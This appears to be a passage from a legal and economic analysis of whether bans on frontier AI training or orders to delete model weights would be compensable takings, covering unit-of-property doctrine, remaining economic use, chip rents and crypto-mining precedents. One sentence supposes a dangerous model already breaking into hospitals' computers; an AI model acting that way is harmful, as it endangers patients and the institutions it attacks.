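Export controls imposed in June 2026 provide a real example of the choice between a model and a business as the unit of property. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied the controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) explains that the controls barred the company from giving any foreign citizen, including its own employees, access to Fable. Anthropic then withdrew the model completely. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout.

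Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic earned $100 million a day, $30 million of it from the two models. Suppose also that customers moved half of that $30 million to Anthropic's other models during the withdrawal, and that without the withdrawal each model's daily earnings would have stayed constant for two years.

| Unit of property | Loss over the 19 days | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|
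| The two models | $570 million of $570 million (100%) | $570 million of $21.9 billion (2.6%) |
| The whole business | $285 million of $1.9 billion (15%) | $285 million of $73 billion (0.4%) |

Using the business as the unit instead of the models reduces the percentage lost, because it adds the income from other models to the denominator and takes the customers' redirected spending out of the numerator. A court would probably use the two-year column, because *Tahoe-Sierra* and *Maritrans* both weigh against considering the period of a restriction in isolation. On these figures the claim would be weak with either unit. If the government had kept the controls in place permanently, the percentages in the 19-day column would apply, and the court would have to choose whether to measure the loss as all of the models' income or 15% of the company's.

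Even then, a loss of all income would not necessarily be a total loss of property. Anthropic still had the weights, and the controls that the Deseret News describes did not forbid access by American citizens. The government would argue that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers. Anthropic would probably reply that it had no practical way to check every user's citizenship. It would have to win that dispute, which concerns the numerator, before the choice of unit could help.

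### Moving the cluster into a subsidiary

A company might try to exclude its other assets from the denominator by putting the training cluster in a subsidiary. This is easier with chips than with land, because the parent can transfer chips by contract without changing lot lines. In the earlier example, the subsidiary would own a cluster worth $1.6 billion before the ban and $940 million afterwards. If a court respected the separation, the government could not add the inference chips or the rest of the business to the denominator.

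The subsidiary's loss would still be only 41%. A change of owner doesn't make the chips worthless, since other companies would pay for them. To claim a total loss, the subsidiary would have to own something with no lawful use, such as a contract that permitted only the forbidden training. A judge might well treat that contract as equivalent to the right to train.

The arrangement could also reduce the subsidiary's claim. The subsidiary would lose little while the parent owed it rent, like the cloud company whose tenant must keep paying. If the parent chose to cancel the rent, the government could argue that the group had caused part of the loss itself.

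In *Maritrans*, the Federal Circuit did not decide whether courts should respect the legal separation between related companies. The claimants included a parent company, its general partner, the partnership that owned the barges and a finance company, and the court followed the parties in treating them as one owner "in the interest of clarity". It still kept this combined owner's other assets out of its calculation. A judge could therefore treat an AI company and its subsidiary as one owner and still measure the loss against the cluster alone.

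A separate owner is more convincing if it has a real business of its own. Suppose outside investors set up a company in 2024 that borrows money to buy chips and rents them to several developers. A court would have little reason to add the developers' assets to that company's property. A subsidiary with no employees and no customer except its parent would look more like the training hall that changed hands just before the vote.

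Selling the affected equipment to a stranger after the ban would be a more genuine division. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that buying land after a regulation takes effect does not automatically prevent the buyer from challenging it. Wiseman asks whether a buyer could then define the unit by purchasing only the affected part. Someone who bought chips this way would have paid the lower price that followed the ban and could hardly argue that they expected to train without restriction, so their claim would probably fail under the *Penn Central* test.

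### The most likely choice

In a claim over hardware, a court would most likely pool the chips and network equipment that the company had used or bought for the forbidden training, and count all their lawful uses when valuing them. This follows *Maritrans* most closely and avoids defining the property by the ban itself. It also fits *Murr*, since a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat equipment bought and used together as one property. If the company constantly moved work between training and inference, the court might treat the whole fleet as the property instead.

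A company that argues that the right to train is a separate unit of property would lose perhaps nine times in ten. The chance that a court would choose the affected hardware as the unit is perhaps two in three. That choice is less certain because *Maritrans* came before *Murr* and no court has applied either decision to AI chips. These odds are rough judgments from a few analogous cases. If the government orders a company to destroy a model or withdraw it permanently, that individual model is probably the best candidate for the unit, but there is too little law on trade secrets to justify much confidence.

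In the example, the loss is 30% for one chip, 35% for the fleet and 41% for the cluster, so there would be no total taking whichever hardware unit is chosen. The result could be different for equipment that is useful only for very large training runs, because pooling it would not add anything of value to the unit.

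## Testing whether any economically viable use remains

Once a court has chosen the unit of property, it must decide whether the ban leaves that unit with any economic use. Even a modest use usually defeats a claim of total taking, so the two sides argue hard about remaining uses that look trivial next to the loss.

### David Lucas's two lots

In 1986 David Lucas bought two residential lots on a South Carolina barrier island, intending to build houses like those next door. Building there did not then require a coastal permit. Two years later the state passed the Beachfront Management Act, which barred him from building any permanent habitable structure on the lots. Lucas did not challenge the Act's validity and argued only that the state had to compensate him. The trial court found the lots "valueless" and awarded him more than $1.2 million. The state's highest court reversed, reasoning that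 the government owes nothing for preventing a harmful use, however much value the owner loses.

Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that reasoning in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). He thought judges could hardly distinguish a rule that prevents harm from one that confers a benefit without relying on their own values. He reasoned that, for an owner, losing every beneficial use of land is practically the same as having the government appropriate it, so the government must pay unless existing nuisance or property law already prohibited the use. The Court sent the case back for the state courts to consider that exception, and warned that the legislature's declaration that building was against the public interest would not be enough to establish it. By analogy, a finding by Congress that frontier training is dangerous would not by itself defeat a claim of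 total taking.

A 2017 review cited by the Ninth Circuit found that landowners won under *Lucas* in only 27 of about 1,700 takings cases over 25 years.

### Crumbs, lava and a wetland

Anthony Palazzolo owned 18 acres in Rhode Island, much of it wetland, and sued when the state would not let him fill it. He asked for $3.15 million, based on an appraiser's estimate for a 74-lot subdivision (Supreme Court, 2001). But he could still build a house on the upland part of the property, which gave it $200,000 in development value. Palazzolo argued that the state could not escape the *Lucas* rule by leaving him "a few crumbs of value". The Court agreed that a state cannot avoid paying by leaving an owner with "a token interest" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2001), but it held that land on which the owner may build a substantial house is not "economically idle", so Palazzolo had not suffered a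 total taking.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bridge Aina Le‘a, LLC v. State of Hawaii Land Use Commission* (2020) concerned 1,060 acres of mostly bare lava on the island of Hawaii. The state had classified the land for urban use in 1989 on the promise of new housing. In 2011, after several owners had failed to build it, the state returned the land to agricultural use. The company's appraiser valued it at $40 million as urban land and $6.36 million as agricultural land:

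(40 − 6.36) / 40 ≈ 84%

A jury found a total taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The land still had substantial value. The company's witnesses agreed that it was poor for farming, but Hawaii's agricultural classification permits many other uses, including solar and wind power. Officials had also granted special permits for quarries and sewage plants on land with that classification. The company offered evidence that many of the permitted uses would be unprofitable, but it did not address all of them.

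A chip owner would face the same burden of proof. Showing that inference was unprofitable would not be enough if the chips could also train small models, run scientific simulations or render films. The Hawaii valuation also included what the appraiser considered a realistic chance that the owner would win back the urban classification. During a temporary pause on AI training, the market price of chips would similarly reflect some hope that the pause would end. The government could probably count that part of the price as remaining value if buyers had good reason for their hope.

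In *Lost Tree*, by contrast, the Federal Circuit upheld an award for a total taking. The wetland lot was worth about $4.25 million with a permit to fill it and $27,500 without one. The government argued that any remaining value, whatever its source, ruled out a total taking. Writing for the court in 2015, Judge Jimmie Reyna rejected that argument because the $27,500 reflected the lot's environmental value as a wetland and not any economic use. He relied on the court's earlier decision in *Loveladies Harbor*, in which a property's value had fallen from more than $2 million to $12,500.

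The government also argued that selling the lot would itself be an economic use. Reyna doubted that anyone would buy it, since mosquito control had left it with stagnant pools. Even if someone did, he thought it unreasonable to call a sale a use of land when the buyer could do nothing productive with it. Uses such as logging and grazing let an owner benefit from keeping the land. He also thought the government's position was circular, because speculators might pay something for worthless land in the hope of winning a takings case, and their offers would then defeat that claim.

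| Case | Value without the restriction | Value with it | Loss | Total taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridge Aina Le‘a* (2020) | $40 million | $6.36 million | 84% | No |
| *Palazzolo* (2001) | $3.15 million | $200,000 | 94% | No |
| *Loveladies Harbor* (1994) | Over $2 million | $12,500 | Over 99% | Yes |
| *Lost Tree* (2015) | $4.25 million | $27,500 | 99.4% | Yes |

The courts did not adopt a cutoff of about 95% or 99%, though these figures might suggest one. The lawyer Robert Thomas (2020), writing about the Hawaii case, described a growing split among lower courts over whether loss of use or loss of value should decide such cases. The Supreme Court declined to review the Hawaii case, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting, according to Certpool.

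The split may matter less than it appears to. The Ninth Circuit called value "determinative", but it also asked whether the remaining value was a token interest or came from noneconomic uses, citing *Lost Tree* as an example. And a claim against a federal AI ban would go to the Federal Circuit, where *Lost Tree* is precedent.

### Use value and salvage value

For equipment, the distinction in *Lost Tree* is roughly between use value, which is what people will pay for something because they can still lawfully use it, and salvage value, which is what they will pay when they can't, for instance for its metal. If a chip sells for $21,000 after a ban because the buyer will use it to answer customers' questions, that is use value. If the only buyer is a recycler offering $20, the chip has only salvage value, and its owner has a much better claim to have lost everything.

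The price is therefore not decisive. A chip that fell from $30,000 to $1,500 would have lost 95% of its value, but it would still have an economic use if the buyer could run it at a profit. *Conti*, the swordfish case, supports looking at what the buyer can do. The fisherman could sell his banned nets because, as Reyna explained, a buyer could fish with them somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a foreign company's offer for training chips would count as use value, unless export controls or an international agreement prevented the sale.

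Salvage value might still defeat a takings claim for chips, even though it would not defeat one for land. *Lost Tree* dealt with land, and Reyna acknowledged that *Lucas* had treated sale as an economic use of some personal property. The government could argue that selling old equipment for parts is an ordinary way for a business to recover money.

### Whether the rule covers movable property

The government could also argue that the total-taking rule doesn't apply to chips or models. Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should know that new regulation might make their property "economically worthless". Reyna summarized his reason as the state's "traditionally high degree of control over commercial dealings". Scalia thought landowners had no reason to expect the same.

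That remark is the government's best authority, but Scalia qualified it. He was discussing property whose "only economically productive use is sale or manufacture for sale", and he cited the eagle-feather case, *Andrus v. Allard*. The owner of chips in a data center keeps them and earns money by running them, much as a landlord earns money from a building. A chip maker's unsold inventory fits Scalia's description better.

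The Supreme Court returned to the remark in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The government had required raisin growers to give up 47% of their crop in one year and 30% in the next. When the Horne family refused and turned away the government's trucks, it fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Ninth Circuit had relied on *Lucas* to hold that personal property gets less protection than land. Chief Justice Roberts answered that *Lucas* "was about regulatory takings, not direct appropriations". He reasoned that owners do not expect the government to take their property away, whatever they should expect from regulation.

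*Horne* therefore helps an AI company whose chips the government seizes, but not one that loses a use of them. Even the Hornes conceded that the government could ban the sale of raisins without automatically owing compensation. Roberts accepted that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as a seizure, but thought the means matter under the Constitution as well as the result. Echeverria and Blumm (2016) wrote that the case raises important questions about how the Takings Clause applies to personal property, from patents to cigarettes.

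The two judges who struck down the Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients in 2002 addressed this question. In the lead opinion of the First Circuit's *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly*, Judge Juan Torruella was "uncomfortable" applying the *Lucas* rule, because *Lucas* concerned land and included a warning about personal property. But he also called such automatic rules "simply shortcuts" through the *Penn Central* test, and thought the choice between *Lucas* and *Penn Central* should not change the result.

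In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, Judge Bruce Selya wrote separately that limiting automatic rules to land was "a crude boundary with no compelling basis in the law". He compared ten undeveloped acres in rural Maine with ten in Manhattan. The Manhattan land is worth more because people will pay more for access to it, and a secret recipe gets its value the same way. He reasoned that if the government effectively removes an owner's right to keep others out, it destroys the value of the land or the recipe.

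Selya has the better argument in principle, since it is hard to see why a company whose building becomes worthless should recover automatically when one whose machine becomes worthless does not. Torruella's caution is closer to what the Supreme Court has written. The courts that handle claims against the United States seem to have assumed that the rule can apply to equipment. According to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Maritrans*, the trial judge considered whether the barges had suffered a categorical (total) taking and found that they had not. This is weak evidence of how courts would rule in future cases, and the government would certainly contest the rule's application if chips or models ever lost all their value.

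### Five assets after a ban

The test gives quite different results for different assets of the same company. The figures below are invented, and those for the chip, the cluster and the half-trained model come from the earlier example.

| Asset | Value without the ban | Value with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI chip | $30,000 | $21,000 | 30% |
| Training cluster, with its network | $1.6 billion | $940 million | 41% |
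| Half-built data center | $700 million | $350 million | 50% |
| Interrupted training run | $1 billion | $200 million | 80% |
| Finished weights that the developer must destroy | $5 billion | Nothing | 100% |

**General-purpose chips** are the easiest case for the government. The $21,000 is use value because buyers want the chips for lawful work, and the earnings from that work affect only the size of the loss. The owner would have a serious claim only if the ban left almost no AI system lawful to run, as the Sanders-Casar bill might if read broadly, and no other computing paid enough to cover electricity.

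**A specialized training cluster** is less flexible but probably still useful. Training a model includes the same basic computation as running one, since the model has to produce an output before the software can adjust its numbers. A chip that can train models can therefore usually run them too, though perhaps inefficiently. The network that links the chips is more specialized, and some of it might have only salvage value after a ban. But a court would probably treat the network and the chips as one piece of property, and the chips would still have lawful uses.

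The value of a half-built data center depends on what it would cost to finish. Suppose that without the ban it would need another $500 million of work and then be worth $1.2 billion, so it is worth $700 million as it stands. With the ban, the owner could spend $550 million to finish it for inference, and it would then be worth $900 million. The unfinished building is still worth $350 million under the ban, so the claim of a total taking fails.

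The case is closer if the site is too remote for inference customers and the finished building would be worth only $400 million. Nobody would then spend $550 million to finish it, so the owner would be left with the land, the electrical connection, and some steel and transformers to sell. The equipment might have only salvage value, but the land and the power connection could still suit a factory or a warehouse. The claim in Hawaii failed even though the land was bare lava, so a claim over a serviced industrial site would probably fail too. The owner's claim would be stronger if local rules allowed only the data center there.

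**An interrupted training run** gives the government a harder case. Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training, so the developer still has a half-trained model when the ban begins, but it may be a poor product. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, which improves the model, and then train it further to follow instructions. If the ban forbids those steps as part of the run, the developer can't turn the saved weights into something customers would pay for.

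If the developer may lawfully sell access to the half-trained model, or use its outputs to train a smaller tool, the $200 million in the table is use value and the loss is partial. If the ban forbids both, the $200 million may be only what a speculator would pay in case the law changes. *Lost Tree* suggests that a court should ignore an offer made in the hope of compensation, but the Hawaii case suggests that it should count a realistic chance of regaining the lost use.

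Timing also weakens the government's case. In *Maritrans*, as MarineLink reported, the Federal Circuit relied on the years in which the company could still operate its barges and recoup part of its investment, whereas a half-trained model has never earned anything. The government might reply that the ban is only a pause, citing *Tahoe-Sierra*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". A model is much less likely to recover its value. After a pause of two or three years, better methods might let another developer train an equally capable model for a fraction of the cost, and the saved weights could be nearly worthless.

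The government's better reply is that the training run was never a separate item of property. The developer spent money on electricity and computing time, which the government did not take, and its hope of selling a finished model was an expectation of profit. The developer still has its data, code and methods, and can use them in smaller runs. A judge would probably accept much of this, because the value of a half-trained model depends largely on a right to finish it. The developer would answer that its weights are an existing trade secret and should not lose protection just because they were unfinished.

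**Finished weights that the developer must destroy** are the hardest case. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. Once the developer has deleted every copy, it cannot run the model, sell it or keep it in case the law changes. Keeping tool AI lawful doesn't leave these weights any use, because they can't be turned into a tool once deleted. A finished model is also easier to treat as its own unit of property than an unfinished training run.

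An order to delete a model's weights might even resemble a seizure. In *Horne*, Roberts reasoned that the growers had lost the whole bundle of rights in their raisins, including the rights to possess, use and dispose of them. A developer loses the same rights when it has to delete its weights. If a court accepted the comparison, Scalia's remark about worthless personal property would not help the government, because it concerned regulation. But the comparison isn't exact, because the government received the raisins and could sell them or give them away, whereas nobody receives deleted weights.

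The government's lawyers could answer that the order regulates a dangerous product and does not appropriate anything, so Scalia's warning applies and the developer has to use the *Penn Central* test. They could add that the developer keeps its data and methods, and so has lost one version of a product, not all its secrets. If the agency had offered to let the developer remove the dangerous capabilities and keep the rest, they could also argue that the developer refused an available economic use.

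They would also rely on the danger itself. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property to protect public health. Musser was writing about laws requiring developers to disclose information, but an order to delete a dangerous model seems closer to those traditional cases. The emergency argument would be strong for a model that was already breaking into hospitals' computers, but much weaker for one that had run safely for a year and had merely used more training FLOP than a new statute allowed.

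## Estimating what idled chips and data centers would earn in lawful work

The $21,000 chip and $940 million cluster in the earlier examples are invented. In a real case, each side would hire an appraiser to estimate what the equipment could earn after the ban. A judge would want evidence that customers exist for the lawful uses and would pay more than it costs to serve them. No government has idled AI chips on this scale, so the appraisers would have to work from company filings, rental prices and a few imperfect precedents, mostly from cryptocurrency mining.

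### What the hardware can do besides frontier training

Chips used for training also work well for inference, because the two share most of their arithmetic, but inference needs fewer chips at a time. During training, the chips have to store each weight along with several running records of how it is changing, which takes about 16 bytes per weight with common methods. Running the finished model takes one or two bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes of memory in training, as much as 200 H100s have, but the finished model fits on 13 to 25. Developers train on far more than 200 chips so that the run doesn't take decades. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000 for a frontier model that a single cluster of a few chips can then run.

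The network is harder to reuse. In a large training run, all the chips must exchange results after every small step, so developers pay for fast links across the whole cluster. In inference, each small group of chips serves its own copy of the model and exchanges little data with the other groups. The links within a group stay useful, but the expensive equipment that joins thousands of groups mostly does not.

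Scientific computing is a lawful use for idled AI chips, but the market is small. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not, and chip makers have been dropping the circuits for it. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while its later B300 can perform little more than one trillion. Frontier, the US Energy Department's supercomputer at Oak Ridge, cost about $600 million. That is less than a thousandth of the nearly $700 billion that, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest this year, much of it for AI. A government lawyer can truthfully list science among the retained uses, but it would not fill many idle data centers. Film rendering is also a poor fit, because the H100 lacks the circuits for tracing light that Nvidia puts in its graphics cards.

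Google's custom chips, called TPUs, can both train and run models, but software written for Nvidia's chips needs adapting before it works on them, so fewer outside customers can rent them at short notice. These chips are no longer a minor category. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000, which together have the computing power of two million H100s.

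A remote site suits most inference if it has enough fiber. A signal can cross the United States and return in under a tenth of a second, while a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer and an AI agent may work for hours. Remote sites may not suit live voice calls or customers who must keep their data in a particular state. Cooling systems also carry over, because the newest racks need liquid cooling for either kind of work, though an ordinary business tenant would have little use for them.

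Power contracts keep their value as long as the chips stay on. If a company must pay for a minimum amount of electricity, used or not, it has a reason to accept quite low rents, since switching the chips off would save little.

### How much capacity a ban would idle

An appraiser also has to know how many chips were doing the banned work. Developers kept this secret until recently, but they have started to disclose it in their IPO filings.

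Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to the estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Not all of the rest was frontier training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), two Epoch AI researchers compared what three companies spent on research computing with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models.

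| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The percentages are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from assumptions about rental prices and efficiency, but the pattern was the same at all three companies.

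Government counsel could use these figures to argue that a FLOP limit forbids only the final runs, since most experiments are small enough to stay lawful. The company would answer that no one would pay for experiments toward a model that can't lawfully be trained. The research limits in MIRI's draft would prohibit many of those experiments anyway.

Either reading gives an estimate of the share of the world's AI chips that a ban would idle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Suppose they used 45% and devoted two-thirds of that to research. A ban that ended all of that research would idle 30% of the supply, while one that ended only the final runs would idle roughly 3% to 7%. These shares may now be too low, because the leading developers expected to expand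 faster than everyone else in 2026.

The ban would hardly affect chips that already do lawful work, such as those Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to developers' models from their own data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developers may be unable to reassign those chips to research. This limit also weakens the argument for treating a developer's whole fleet as one pool of property, since the developer can't freely move work across all of it.

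### Rents, running costs and useful lives

Rental prices are the best evidence of what a chip can earn. In 2025 the smaller cloud companies typically listed these prices for Nvidia's three main generations:

| Chip | Year introduced | Approximate rent per hour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $1.30 to $2 |
| H100 | 2022 | $2 to $3 |
| B200 | 2024 | $3 to $5 |

Large clouds often charged more, and customers who committed for years paid less. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links.

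Rental prices can change a lot without any ban. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage, and its price fell by well over half in two years because supply caught up. An owner can't recover that kind of loss from the government, because but-for value has to include whatever the market would have done without the ban.

Computing became scarce again in 2026. In an amended filing, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts (described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, so the short-notice rentals were about half of the total. The owner of an idle chip would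 have found a renter quickly that autumn. But an appraiser should not assume that the short-notice price would hold under a ban, since much of the demand behind it came from research that the ban would stop.

The owner's running costs set a floor. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so a gigawatt could support some 714,000 of them:

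$0.9 billion / (714,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.14 per chip-hour

At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the owner clears about $1.86 toward the cost of the equipment. The rent would have to fall by 93% before the owner did better by switching the chip off. To recover the $38 billion over five years, ignoring interest, the same data center would need about $8.5 billion a year in revenue, although the building and power connection would last much longer. If revenue is between $0.9 billion and $8.5 billion a year, the investment may be a bad one, but the property still has an economic use. With all 714,000 chips rented around the clock, that range is 14 cents to about $1.36 per chip-hour.

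How long the chips keep earning matters as much as the rent. In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave have used six years, and the cloud company Nebius has used four. In 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. A $30,000 chip that is three years old would have a book value of $15,000 under a six-year life and $7,500 under a four-year one.

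Neither number is a market value, but both would come up in cross-examination. A company that had told investors its chips would earn money for six years would find it awkward to argue, once it could no longer train frontier models, that they were useful for only three. Cloud companies were still renting out the A100 five years after its introduction, which supports the longer estimates.

### The glut

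If a ban idles many chips at once, their owners will all look for lawful work at the same time and bid down the rent. A simple model shows how far. Let *s* be the share of all AI chips that the ban idles, and let *e* be the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. Before the ban, lawful work used a share of 1 − *s*. Afterwards it has to use everything, so the price must fall until customers want that much:

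new rent / old rent = (1 − s)^(1/e)

With 30% of chips idled and an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio is 0.7², or 0.49, so the rent roughly halves. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity, so the cases below use a wide range. They start from a rent of $2 and a running cost of 14 cents.

| Case | Chips idled | Elasticity | New rent | Fall in rent | Fall in what the owner clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
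| Low | 5% | 2 | $1.95 | 3% | 3% |
| Middle | 15% | 1 | $1.70 | 15% | 16% |
| High | 30% | 0.5 | $0.98 | 51% | 55% |

The chip's value depends on the last column, which falls faster than the rent because the running costs stay the same. The 30% drop in chip prices in the earlier example would require a fairly severe glut, such as 30% of chips idled with an elasticity of about 1.

Even the high case is far from a total loss. With an elasticity of 0.5, a ban would have to idle about 74% of the world's AI chips to lower the rent to 14 cents. That could happen only if the law also stopped most inference, as the Sanders-Casar bill might if read broadly.

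The model is based on two assumptions, that the world is one market and that demand for lawful work would not change. Owners would dispute the second one first. Customers have kept spending more partly because each new AI model could do things the last one couldn't, and a ban would slow or stop those improvements. If customers wanted 20% less computing at every price, the rent in the high case would fall 69%, to about 63 cents. Existing commitments could make this worse. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. But its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a developer defaulted after a ban, its landlords would have to find new tenants in a falling market while chips already on order kept arriving.

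Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply them. If a ban idled 30% of chips, the supply available for lawful work would rise by 43%. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, and at that rate it grows by 43% in about four and a half months. A surplus of that size could disappear within a year if lawful demand kept growing and companies cut their orders for new chips.

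A ban would also make chips lose value more slowly. Chips lose value mainly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply and newer models need more memory than older chips have. If models stopped growing, the memory problem would largely disappear, and competition from newer chips would weaken if chip makers released new generations less often. Suppose a chip's net earnings normally fall by 30% a year, but would fall by only 15% under a ban. Over five years the chip would earn 3.71 times its first-year amount instead of 2.77 times, an increase of about a third. In the middle case, that more than makes up for the glut and leaves the chip worth about 12% more than before. In the high case, it reduces the loss from 55% to 40%.

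The middle case would help the government, because in it the claimant loses nothing on its chips. But the 15% figure is only a guess, and chip makers would still compete for inference customers. The fairest estimate seems to be a loss of between zero and about half on general-purpose chips, though losses could be higher if demand collapses.

### How much training would remain

Owners could also use idle chips to train smaller models. Denain and Wu give a formula for the cost of a run, which divides its FLOP by what a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplies by the hourly rent. For a run at MIRI's Strict Threshold, on chips that achieve a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour:

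10^24 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $2.2 million

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. To spend that much on the largest training runs MIRI would permit, it would have to train more than 2,200 models. A run at 10^25 FLOP, where the Sanders-Casar pause begins, costs about $22 million, so it would take about 220 of them. A run at Aguirre's cap costs about $2.2 billion, so two or three would use the whole budget.

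Small-scale training is therefore a minor retained use under MIRI's draft. There may be a market for hundreds of specialized models, in medicine or engineering for example, but training them would hardly occupy the clusters that trained frontier models. Better methods could make the permitted runs more valuable, if the draft's limits on research didn't block those methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years.

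### What happened to the miners

Cryptocurrency mining offers two natural experiments. Until September 2022, people earned money by running graphics cards around the clock to process transactions on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. On September 15, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which ended the cards' main source of income.

Many miners moved to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, where computing power rose several-fold within days. But those currencies paid out a fixed number of new coins however many people mined them, so more miners split the same income. In the glut model's terms, the elasticity was 1 and the idled share was very large, because Ethereum had provided the great majority of graphics cards' mining income. Most miners paying ordinary electricity prices could no longer cover their costs.

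The cards still had resale value because gamers wanted them. A used GeForce RTX 3080 sold for well over $1,000 in early 2022 and for roughly $600 by September. Much of that fall came before the switch, as cryptocurrency prices dropped and new cards became easier to find. Nvidia had also sold mining-only cards, which gamers had no use for because they had no socket for a screen. An owner of specialized training equipment would compare it to the mining-only cards, while the government would compare ordinary AI chips to the RTX 3080.

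CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum miner, is often cited as a successful conversion. It had begun renting out computing before Ethereum ended mining, and its revenue was $1.9 billion in 2024. But that growth came from data-center chips that it bought new, mostly not from converted mining equipment.

Bitcoin miners had the opposite problem. Their machines can do only one calculation, so they are useless for AI, but their sites have large power connections that AI companies want. In June 2024 the miner Core Scientific, which had left bankruptcy that January, announced 12-year contracts to host CoreWeave's chips at sites with about 200 megawatts of capacity. It expected more than $3.5 billion in revenue over that term, or roughly $1.5 million per megawatt each year, and CoreWeave agreed to fund the modifications. Converting a site is expensive because a mining hall can be little more than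 a shed with fans, whereas AI chips need liquid cooling, backup power and fast fiber. A building of that standard commonly costs around $10 million per megawatt, excluding the chips.

In November 2025 another miner, IREN, agreed to provide Microsoft with AI computing from its campus in Childress, Texas, for $9.7 billion over five years. IREN had to order $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment and was putting up new liquid-cooled buildings for them. The contract covers about 200 megawatts, so it is worth about $9.7 million per megawatt each year, more than six times what Core Scientific expected for space and power alone. The deals differ in date and quality, but the gap suggests that most of the rental value comes from the chips. If officials under MIRI's agreement moved a company's chips to another site, the owner of the empty building would keep only the smaller part of that value.

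An idled AI cluster is better placed than either kind of miner, because both its chips and its building suit the lawful work. SpaceX disclosed in 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, the data center in Memphis that xAI built to train Grok. One developer's training site can evidently be worth $15 billion a year to another. The agreement is only a partial example, though, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice and Anthropic is free to use the capacity for research.

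All the successful conversions took place during an AI boom, which weakens them as evidence. Bitcoin miners found tenants because developers were racing to train and sell better models. After a ban, owners would be looking for tenants in a market that had just lost some of its largest customers.

### Would tool AI still be an enormous industry?

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre predicts that lawful tool AI "would still be an enormous industry". He argues that training and running smaller models would still take huge amounts of specialized hardware, and that software companies would invest in making those models better, more varied and more specialized instead of bigger.

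Revenue in 2026 largely supports his view. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers' use of tokens, which is payment for inference. Serving customers also appears to be profitable in itself. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on the computing used to serve customers. The technology analyst Evans (2026) also thinks inference clearly has positive gross margins, though he thinks the industry is very far from working out its prices.

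Much of the AI industry's recent growth came from agents that write software with little supervision. These agents combine autonomy, generality and high capability, the combination Aguirre would regulate most strictly, so some of the industry's best-selling products may not be tool AI in his sense. If strict approval rules made those agents unprofitable, the remaining market would still be large, but it would need fewer chips.

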